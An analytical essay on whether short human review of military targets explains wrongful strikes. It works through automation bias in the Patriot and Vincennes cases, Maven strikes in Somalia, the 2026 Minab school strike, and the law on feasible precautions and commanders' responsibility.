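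They also lacked information that other people had. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Cove adds that they would have been more likely to override the computer if they had known that the track was one of a pair, because the other Tornado's transponder worked.

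Hawley blames the Army for trusting Patriot naively and for drilling crews in routines instead of teaching them when the system fails. He had warned about this in a 1992 paper. In his view, a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its settings. People are also poor at watching a reliable machine for hours, and when something odd happens they need time to work out what is happening. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that training is only part of the remedy, since interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

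After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow time for a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the Patriot destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot in the rush, so keeping the launchers on standby gave no extra protection.

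### When extra time helps

On the *Vincennes*, the decisive fact was on a nearby console, and a few more seconds would have been enough for the air-warfare officer, provided he used them to look. For the Patriot crew, it was at a headquarters they could barely reach. They needed either a better connection or the patience to wait until the aircraft's movements showed that the computer was wrong.

Extra time therefore helps a reviewer who has *independent information*, meaning evidence that could contradict the target file when the file is wrong. A new photograph of the warehouse is independent of a two-year-old label, as is a no-strike list compiled by other people from other sources. A second officer reading the same file adds no independent information, because he will see the same old picture and probably reach the same conclusion. Three other people on the *Vincennes* also believed the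 airliner was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached that view separately, so their agreement was weak evidence.

B.'s 20-second voice check in Gaza could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had wrongly marked a male teacher or bus driver. Listening for ten minutes would not have changed this unless he also examined the intelligence behind the score.

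How much this matters depends on the number of targets:

*wrong targets struck = targets proposed × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)*

The catch rate is the share of wrong targets that reviewers stop. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of these, the force strikes 5 wrong targets. If they catch 60%, it strikes 20. Now suppose the force doubles its pace to 2,000 targets and the rushed reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. It then strikes 40 wrong targets instead of 5. To bring that back down to 5 through better software alone, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

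The two catch rates could also come from the same reviewers with different information. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are visible in the file, such as coordinates that point to the wrong building, and the other 20 are hidden because the file is out of date. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Review | Visible errors caught (of 30) | Hidden errors caught (of 20) | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|
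| One minute, file only | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Ten minutes, file only | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| One hour, file only | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Ten minutes, file plus new image | 30 | 15 | 5 |

A reviewer who has ten minutes instead of one catches 15 more wrong targets. Another fifty minutes adds none, but a new satellite image lets the reviewer catch another 15. A reviewer with 86 seconds can't order an image and wait for it, so a short window can rule out the only check that would have worked. Staff can avoid this problem by collecting new images before the file reaches the reviewer, at least for fixed targets such as buildings.

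Tougher review can also lead nervous reviewers to reject correct targets. If they reject 10% of the 950 correct targets, the force forgoes 95 strikes, some of which may be against launchers that are about to fire. Independent information reduces this problem too, because it helps reviewers confirm correct targets as well as reject wrong ones.

### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

Real catch rates for targeting software are not public. The nearest thing to field evidence is a November 2026 analysis by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the main counts, each covering two years:

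| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That is about 35 more than before, or roughly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance.

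Other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The new rules also came nine months before Maven, so they already applied during part of the "before" period.

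A fair comparison would compare strikes aided by Maven with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. The biggest obstacle is that the number of strikes Maven aided is classified. According to Airwars, the US military did not publicly link the software to particular strikes until February 2024.

The analysis is stronger as a reply to people who claim that Maven protected civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm in Somalia, and the early software was unreliable. Bot Mutiny cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, where Maven's developers had thousands of hours of drone footage to train the models on.

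Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

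If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. The public record doesn't show how much time the commander had to find out who was inside, or whether he had any way to do so.

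## Was short review the cause of the Minab school strike?

Short review probably did not cause the strike in the simplest sense, because there is no evidence that anyone approved it after looking at the target for only a few seconds. Planners had listed the building as a target years earlier, and reviewers probably looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Haste seems to have done more harm earlier, when senior commanders reportedly ignored warnings of outdated intelligence to avoid delaying the target lists.

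The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Nearly everything the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect their own part of the military.

### The strike and the death toll

US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day there. At about 11 a.m., after hearing of attacks on Tehran, the staff decided to close the school and began phoning parents to collect their children. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, timed the start of the attack on the area at about 11:22. Nine strikes landed within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building they hit. The explosion destroyed at least half of it.

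In its July reconstruction, AP (2026) could say only that at least one missile had hit the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, which reported that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. The missiles therefore hit where they were aimed, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

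Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. The most detailed breakdown lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. Three more children were never found and are presumed dead by the authorities, which may be why some sources give 123 children and others 120. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iran's Press TV, gives 168 dead, including 123 children. But according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Iranian state media also gave 168 as the number of children alone, plus 14 adults. Someone may have mistaken the total for a count of children.

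In a July letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, US senators cited reports of at least 175 victims, about 120 of them children. They wrote that the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

Some of the confusion over the death toll comes from the state of the bodies. In July, Iranian officials said that searchers had found 62 more fragments, which DNA tests matched to 32 pupils. Early counts also relied on guesses about how many people lay under the rubble, and some totals may include people who died in neighbouring buildings, such as a clinic that another missile hit. Most recent counts include about 120 children and differ mainly in the number of adults.

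### From naval base to school

In 2013 the school building stood inside a walled compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy. Satellite images show that by October 2016 a wall separated the school from the rest of the compound. The school had three entrances of its own, none with a military checkpoint. A football pitch was visible by August 2017, and by 2018 the yard walls were painted pink and blue. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

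The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the US used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to early 2019, when the wall had stood for more than two years. If the figure is right, the image already showed the wall and the pitch, and a reviewer who studied it for long enough had some chance of noticing them.

Albergotti's account makes this seem unlikely. He describes the changes as subtle and writes that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared a current image with an older one. A football pitch beside a barracks would not by itself be a reason for doubt, since soldiers also play football. If the image was ten years old, it may not have shown the wall or the pitch.

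### How the error lasted until the strike

Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by the Oman Observer. Reports differ on how the US had labelled the building. The Washington Post (2026) reported that it was on the target list as a factory, while the Los Angeles Times, as cited by The Decoder, described it as a naval facility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) considers the use of outdated intelligence itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

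According to Albergotti, human reviewers would have looked over the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, as they normally do. Nobody has published a record of what reviewers did with this file.

Someone in the chain had also received a warning. The platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on three unnamed CNN sources. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), based on the same CNN report, quotes messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". One said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

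It is unclear whether anyone did the optional vetting of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, but CNN's sources describe something close to skipping it. One possible explanation is that the alerts had become routine. Some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If a warning appears on a large share of targets, commanders may stop paying attention to it.

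In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

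A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once analysts have entered a target, they may not review it again until someone considers a strike. But according to the Los Angeles Times, people reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the record. Perhaps they checked only that it was still standing. Either way, the US military had about seven years to move one note from one system to another, so giving the last reviewer a few extra minutes seems minor by comparison.

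### What could a longer final review have caught?

More time would have helped only if reviewers had spent it on a check that could reveal the school.

| Check | What it could have revealed | Did anyone do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Study the old image for longer | The wall and the pitch, if the image dates from about 2019 | Unknown |
| Compare it with a new image | The wall, the pitch and the separate entrances | Unclear |
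| Search the internet | The school's website and business listing | No sign that anyone did |
| Search other intelligence tools | The analyst's 2019 note | Apparently not |
| Recheck the intelligence, as the alerts asked | Possibly all of these | Commanders reportedly went ahead without it |

An internet search takes a few minutes, so a reviewer could have done one even in a short review. A new satellite image takes longer to get, but the United States had been building up forces in the region for weeks and knew where its fixed targets were.

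US forces may also have had a chance to stop a later strike. Iranian news outlets began reporting at 1:47 p.m. that missiles had hit a girls' school, and by some accounts a second round of strikes came at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reassessed the target in between. They would have had about 43 minutes, but in that time someone had to see the news, match the school to a set of coordinates and reach the people about to fire.

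It is uncertain whether the later strikes hit the school again. Two medics and a parent told Middle East Eye that a second missile killed children whom the principal had moved to a prayer room after the first hit. If the second missile came within minutes of the first, no news report could have come in time to stop it.

### Human error and old data

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who build target lists. They say the Minab compound was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that analysts either missed the school or failed to add it to the database. Later reporting on the 2019 note supports the second possibility. At least one analyst noticed the change, but nobody added it to the database.

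Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, which is harder to accept because a model that reads only the target database will repeat the database's label. It could have identified the school only if someone had given it current images or internet access.

Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. This would probably have caught the error at Minab, since the school was easy to find online. Such software would be most useful for thousands of old records, which people rarely have time to check one by one. An analyst could have done the same check by hand for a single building on the next day's strike list.

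If this explanation is right, another hour reviewing the same file might not have stopped the strike. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His standard seems fair for a fixed target, particularly one with a warning on it.

### Haste and software

The case for blaming haste rests mainly on Bloomberg's September investigation, in which officials described a "cascade of preventable failures". Bloomberg reported that President Trump pressed for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for compiling targets. Officials said there was not enough time to determine the targets definitively, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet RT en Español.

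This is the best evidence that time was short, but it covers the days spent planning a whole campaign and doesn't show how long the review of the school took. Officials who helped to approve the list also have a reason to stress the deadline, because running out of time looks less blameworthy than ignoring a warning.

The officials named overreliance on AI as another cause. Erfan's article lists it alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, although the headline presents this as the Pentagon blaming AI. None of these accounts shows that software chose the school, and the building had been in the target database for years.

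Software could still have contributed by pulling up the old record and placing it in a ranked list, where it would have looked much like one an analyst had checked that week. Without the decision record, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

The alerts also showed which targets needed more time. Commanders could have left those for the second day and struck the rest on the first.

Waiting a day would have given up surprise, which matters when the target is a base full of missile boats. Surprise probably mattered less at Minab, where Forensic Architecture judged that the naval unit's work was probably administrative. The town's mayor said the compound had been empty for about 15 years, though as an Iranian official he had reason to play down its military use.

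A longer review could well have stopped the strike if commanders had used the time to act on the alerts, but an extra week might have changed nothing if they were prepared to ignore them.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, an NPR story published by WBHM. Senator Gillibrand's office says lawmakers pressed him to account for the staffing changes.

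The cuts may explain why fewer people were in a position to catch the error. Staff whose job is to find schools and clinics near a target would have had a reason to look up this school, and they would have brought information from outside the target file. The cuts cannot explain why the record was wrong, because the wall went up by 2016 and the analyst wrote the note in 2019, before Hegseth took office in January 2025.

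But nobody has shown that such staff would have seen this file, even at full strength. They would also have needed to see it before the final hours, while planners could still remove a target without disrupting the schedule. The commanders who reportedly ignored the alerts could have ignored the staff too. This explanation has the least direct evidence of the three so far, although Bloomberg's sources count the cuts among the causes.

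### An inquiry that stays closed

On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two days later, Trump said Iran had done it. By 11 March the military had opened a formal investigation, and a US official told NPR it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike.

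The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

CNN reported in July that the Minab strike had not received the full damage assessment that would normally be part of the evidence. Analysts assess the damage from a strike in up to three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and for Minab they took less than a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that nobody had ordered this stage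 by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

A US official told CNN that the Pentagon intended the independent investigation to replace the third stage. This had some justification, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own mistake. But as one of Cohen's sources pointed out, investigators could have used the DIA's analysis as evidence without letting the agency decide who was at fault.

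The same source suspected that Pentagon leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of a 2025 dispute. That year, a third-stage DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. The suggested motive comes from one unnamed person, though the dispute itself is on the record.

Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, according to Cohen's sources. The war was still going on, and if old records and ignored alerts had caused one bad strike, the staff preparing other strikes needed to know within days.

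In June it emerged that the Pentagon might classify the report, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. Trump said that "mistakes are made; war is nasty". The Senate's draft defence bill would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). In July Trump accepted that old intelligence might have been to blame, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

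Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story from 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no report before the midterm elections on 3 November, although the investigation had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had not publicly confirmed the delay, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). No report appears to have come out by early December.

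If the Pentagon releases it, the most useful details about review time would be when the alerts about Minab first appeared, who dismissed them, and how long a recheck would have taken.

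## Does lack of time excuse a failure to verify a target?

Lack of time can excuse a failure to verify a target when the enemy sets the deadline. A crew with three minutes before a missile lands can skip checks that planners with three weeks would have to make. Lawyers disagree more about attackers who cause their own lack of time, for example by ordering a thousand strikes in a day and assigning twenty people to check them. No international court appears to have ruled directly on that question.

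### The rules on choosing and checking a target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, a building counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's use as a barracks in 2013 therefore does not by itself make it a lawful target in 2026. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) applies both conditions to civilian infrastructure.

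Under Article 52, attackers who are unsure whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military action must also presume that it is not. This presumption alone would have done little at Minab. It covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and a reviewer who sees a military label may not feel any doubt unless someone has checked the label first.

Article 57 applies both to people who plan an attack and to people who approve it. They must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is not civilian, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians during an operation.

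An attacker can break Article 57 without breaking the rule of distinction. A force that bombs a warehouse without checking it has broken Article 57 even if the warehouse turns out to hold missiles. If a force makes every feasible check and still hits a clinic, it has complied with Article 57, but lawyers disagree about whether it has broken the rule of distinction.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats distinction as an objective rule, so the target must actually be a military objective. It says the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful as sufficient. In practice, the US standard still requires adequate checks, because a belief is hardly reasonable if nobody did enough to support it.

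The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but Boothby (2026), a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that its rules on distinction bind all three. His view rests on *customary law*, which binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. The Yugoslavia tribunal's advisers reached a similar conclusion in 2000 about the definition of a military objective.

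Kumar (2026), of Human Rights Watch, writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law. Kumar also quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which since 2023 has recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Earlier editions had denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The change is welcome, but it doesn't settle how old the available information can be, and a ten-year-old database entry identifying the site as a naval base is still available information.

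Israeli writers use similar language. According to an article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the Israel Defense Forces take all feasible precautions in light of the circumstances at the time. One of the article's examples is bombing weapons factories at night, so the timing of a strike can itself be a precaution.

### What a reasonable commander would do

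A precaution can be possible without being "feasible". A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Just Security lists time and available resources among those circumstances.

A committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute" in its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*. Commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets, and must direct their forces to use the technical means they have. They keep some discretion over which resources to use and how.

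Lawyers often judge whether an attacker did enough by asking what a *reasonable commander* would have done in the same position. The committee used this test to weigh military gain against civilian harm, since a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would probably value the two differently. In the later case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal's judges applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available". Someone who has the right information but doesn't look at it fails that test.

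Time affects both standards, because it limits which checks are practicable and lawyers consider it when they ask what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position. But lack of time excuses omitting a check only if there was no time to make it. The air-warfare officer on the *Vincennes* could not have traced the airliner's flight plan through several civilian agencies in the time available, but he had time to look at the altitude on the console in front of him.

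Militaries are usually the first to judge whether their own forces took all feasible precautions, and they can be lenient. In March 2017 the US-led coalition hit a boarding school in Mansourah, Syria, where displaced families were living, and killed dozens of civilians. According to GCPEA, a coalition that campaigns against attacks on education, a US report found a few months later that the attackers had taken all feasible precautions. GCPEA thinks the attackers either did not try to find out whether civilians were there or failed to avoid harming them.

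Kumar describes a similar split over a US strike on a Syrian mosque that killed 38 people, including five children. A United Nations commission found that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions, while the United States stopped short of finding fault. Because the standard is so flexible, the outcome depends heavily on who applies it and what evidence they can see.

### Who answers for the shortage of time?

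The case for judging commanders only on the information and time they had goes back to the trials after the Second World War. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to destroy much of Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated from Soviet forces that he believed were close behind. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation. It accepted that he may have been wrong about the military need but judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

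The Pentagon's manual likewise requires people to act in good faith on "the information available to them at the time", and it does not treat poor military judgment as a violation by itself. This seems right as far as it goes, because nobody can act on information they have no way of getting. If courts judged strikes by their results, a careful commander would be as guilty as a careless one whenever something went wrong, and commanders would gain nothing legally by being careful.

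The best argument for also excusing a commander who chose the pace is that speed has military value. A force that hits a thousand sites on the first day might destroy launchers before the enemy can move them. If what is feasible depends partly on military considerations, a commander may accept shorter checks to keep that advantage, just as he may send fewer scouts to avoid giving away an attack.

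Critics answer that this would let a force reduce its legal duties by changing its own schedule. Suppose a new satellite image takes five minutes to pull up and compare with an old one. A commander could make that comparison impracticable by cutting reviews from ten minutes to one, or by dismissing half his reviewers, and then say that the law never required it.

The text of Article 57 supports the critics, because it covers those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it. The ICTY committee's requirement of an effective intelligence system also supports them, because commanders have to build that system before any particular strike. Kumar quotes commentators who write that the duty to get information in advance "can run up the chain of command to potentially the highest levels". Someone higher in the chain can order new imagery or postpone an operation even if a junior officer cannot.

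General international law supports the same conclusion, though only by analogy. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility bar a state from pleading *force majeure*, meaning an irresistible event, if its own conduct produced the situation, or necessity if it contributed to the emergency. A court could reasonably treat feasibility differently, because these defences excuse a state that has already broken a rule, while feasibility helps to decide whether it has broken one.

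Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider each person separately. A reviewer who has 86 seconds to check a target did not choose that limit, so it is one of the circumstances she acted under. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) objects to holding such a reviewer responsible for outcomes she could not realistically predict or prevent. The limit resulted from a decision by the commander who set the pace. We can fairly judge that decision by the information and time he had when he made it, and he may have had weeks.

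Speed and verification still conflict to some extent when speed has real military value. In those cases, it seems sensible to ask how much military advantage checking that particular target would have sacrificed. The need to hit mobile launchers within an hour justifies short checks on launchers, but not on buildings.

But it would go too far to say that attackers can never use a shortage of time they created as an excuse. Almost every attacker has some choice about when to attack, and no army could prepare for every target it might want to strike. A force that hurries because its allies are about to be overrun has chosen to hurry, but few people would say it made up its shortage of time.

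### A missile in flight and a building on a list

In the earlier example of a missile that will land in 200 seconds, the crew has to decide whether the dot on the screen is a missile or an airliner. Article 57 still applies, since the Protocol's definition of an attack includes defensive fire.

The crew should do the checks they have time for, such as querying the transponder and watching the altitude. If they do these properly and still shoot down an airliner, they have probably taken feasible precautions. The enemy caused the shortage of time, so considering who caused it makes little difference to the crew.

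The time available before an engagement could affect whether the crew's superiors are excused. Suppose the army had months to connect the battery to civilian air traffic data but never did. The crew could truthfully say that they had no time to get the data, but the people who deployed the battery would find that harder to claim.

A reviewer may get one minute to look at a building that has been on a target list for years, along with a file that lists it as a barracks. She may have done all she could in that minute. But the force had much more time, and the build-up to an attack gives it a reason to use that time.

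The checks need not take long. A ten-minute search of current maps, business listings and news for each of a thousand buildings takes 10,000 minutes, or a little over eight hours for twenty people. A force that spends weeks moving ships into position would struggle to show that it could not spare twenty people for a day. It could also have made sure in advance that it had enough people with the necessary language skills and security clearances.

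Planners attacking a fixed target can also wait. If they cannot verify a barracks by Saturday, they can usually strike it on Sunday or leave it alone, whereas people may die if a crew waits for certainty about an incoming missile. Article 57 requires planners to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for failing to verify a fixed target unless delay would have serious consequences.

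RUSI emphasizes whether the targeting process forces someone to check that the data are current. It contrasts the opening day in Iran with Operation Midnight Hammer, the 2025 US attack on Iranian nuclear sites, for which planners had confirmed every pairing of weapon and target beforehand. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 operation had far fewer targets, although planners also chose the number of targets.

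Attackers have one useful precedent for fixed buildings. On 7 May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US officials had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office, and killed three people. The ICTY committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information another agency had supplied.

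Central Command could make a similar argument about the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on Minab. But the committee was considering whether individuals were criminally responsible, which is much harder to establish than a state's failure to take feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right, Minab also differs from Belgrade because commanders had a warning that the information was old.

### The train at Grdelica

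The same committee examined a strike in which the crew had only seconds. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia, around the middle of the day. A passenger train was crossing, and two bombs hit it. The committee counted at least ten dead and 15 injured. Amnesty International, in an account that appears in ICRC's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia*, gives at least 12 dead. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

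General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the pilot launched the first bomb from several miles away without knowing that a train was coming. The pilot was steering the bomb towards a point on the bridge when he saw a flash of movement "with less than a second to go", too late to divert it.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied NATO's cockpit video, argued that it ran faster than real time and that the crew had much longer to react than it suggested. He also thought that a second crew member controlled the bombs and aimed at the train on purpose.

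The committee found that it did not need to resolve the dispute over timing. Even on Wenz's figures, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft and with other tasks to do. The aiming point had stayed on the bridge, and the train came into view only while the bomb was in the air. The committee concluded that the bridge was a legitimate target, that the crew had not aimed at the train, and that the first bomb gave no basis for an investigation.

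The second bomb is harder to excuse. According to Clark, the pilot realised he had hit the train and the bridge was still standing, so he circled back and aimed at the other end. Smoke and cloud then covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward into the path of the bomb. The crew may again have had only seconds once the bomb was close, but this time they knew before they released it that a damaged passenger train was on or near a bridge about 50 metres long.

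Amnesty argued that the attack should have stopped there. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident. They also saw no reason to investigate anyone higher in the chain of command. The tribunal brought no charges against NATO personnel.

This only modestly supports a defence based on lack of time. The committee was deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, which required signs of intention or recklessness, so it could decline to recommend one without finding that NATO had taken every feasible precaution. It also worked entirely from documents and, as CBS News (2000) reported, did not interview the people who directed or flew the campaign.

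The committee's reasoning also focused mostly on the crew. In training slides on the case, Australia's civil-military centre asks students what could have prevented the deaths (ACMC, 2024). One answer is to attack the bridge when no passenger train is due. The crew had a few seconds to notice the train, but planners had chosen the hour of the attack, and a bridge does not normally have to be destroyed at midday.

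### How lawyers judge the Minab strike

Most published legal analyses conclude that the Minab strike probably broke the law of armed conflict, if the reported facts are correct. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based experts in international law signed a statement on 2 April that called a violation likely. They included Michael Schmitt, who wrote the article on civilian infrastructure.

Human Rights Watch took one of the earliest and firmest positions. Its Washington director said the preliminary US findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", and that the military "clearly" had not taken all feasible precautions. This was a quick judgment, since the findings had reached the public only through a newspaper. Kumar is more careful and says that whether there was a breach depends on what US forces failed to do, such as keeping their no-strike lists up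 to date.

Just Security finds two violations. The attack hit a civilian building, which on its face breaks the rule of distinction, and planners relied on data that were years out of date. The argument about the data is particularly convincing because it answers the usual excuses. The building could not move, US forces could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed that the building had become a school. Just Security also notes that a military lawyer who reviewed the same old data would not have found the mistake, so it attributes the failure more to the system than to any individual.

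Boothby thinks the attack appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but he leaves the inquiry to decide whether the attackers took enough care. His analysis combines two principles: investigators must judge planners on what they knew at the time, and attackers must gather as much relevant information as possible beforehand. He points out that a long military build-up had given the attackers "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets carefully.

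He adds that Iran may have broken its own duty to protect civilians by putting a school next to a naval compound. That may well be true, but the attacker still has to verify the target. If anything, planners who know that schools are sometimes next to bases have more reason to check.

| Analysis | Did the strike break the rule of distinction? | Did US forces do enough to verify? | Was it a war crime? |
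|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | No finding of deliberate targeting | No | If deliberate or reckless |
| Kumar | Leaves this to investigators | Probably not | Possibly, if reckless |
| Just Security | Yes, on its face | No | Unlikely on the facts known in March |
| Boothby | Apparently | For the inquiry to decide | Only if the attackers had the required intent and knowledge |

The UN fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes that reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. "Indiscriminate" seems an awkward word for a missile strike that hit exactly the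 building its planners had chosen. The term can cover any attack not directed at a specific military objective, but it better describes a force that fires without caring what it hits than one that has mislabelled a building.

Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, consider whether the strike violated the law. They address US accountability in a separate article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. It is useful to separate these questions because a state can break the rules on precautions without any of its officers committing a crime.

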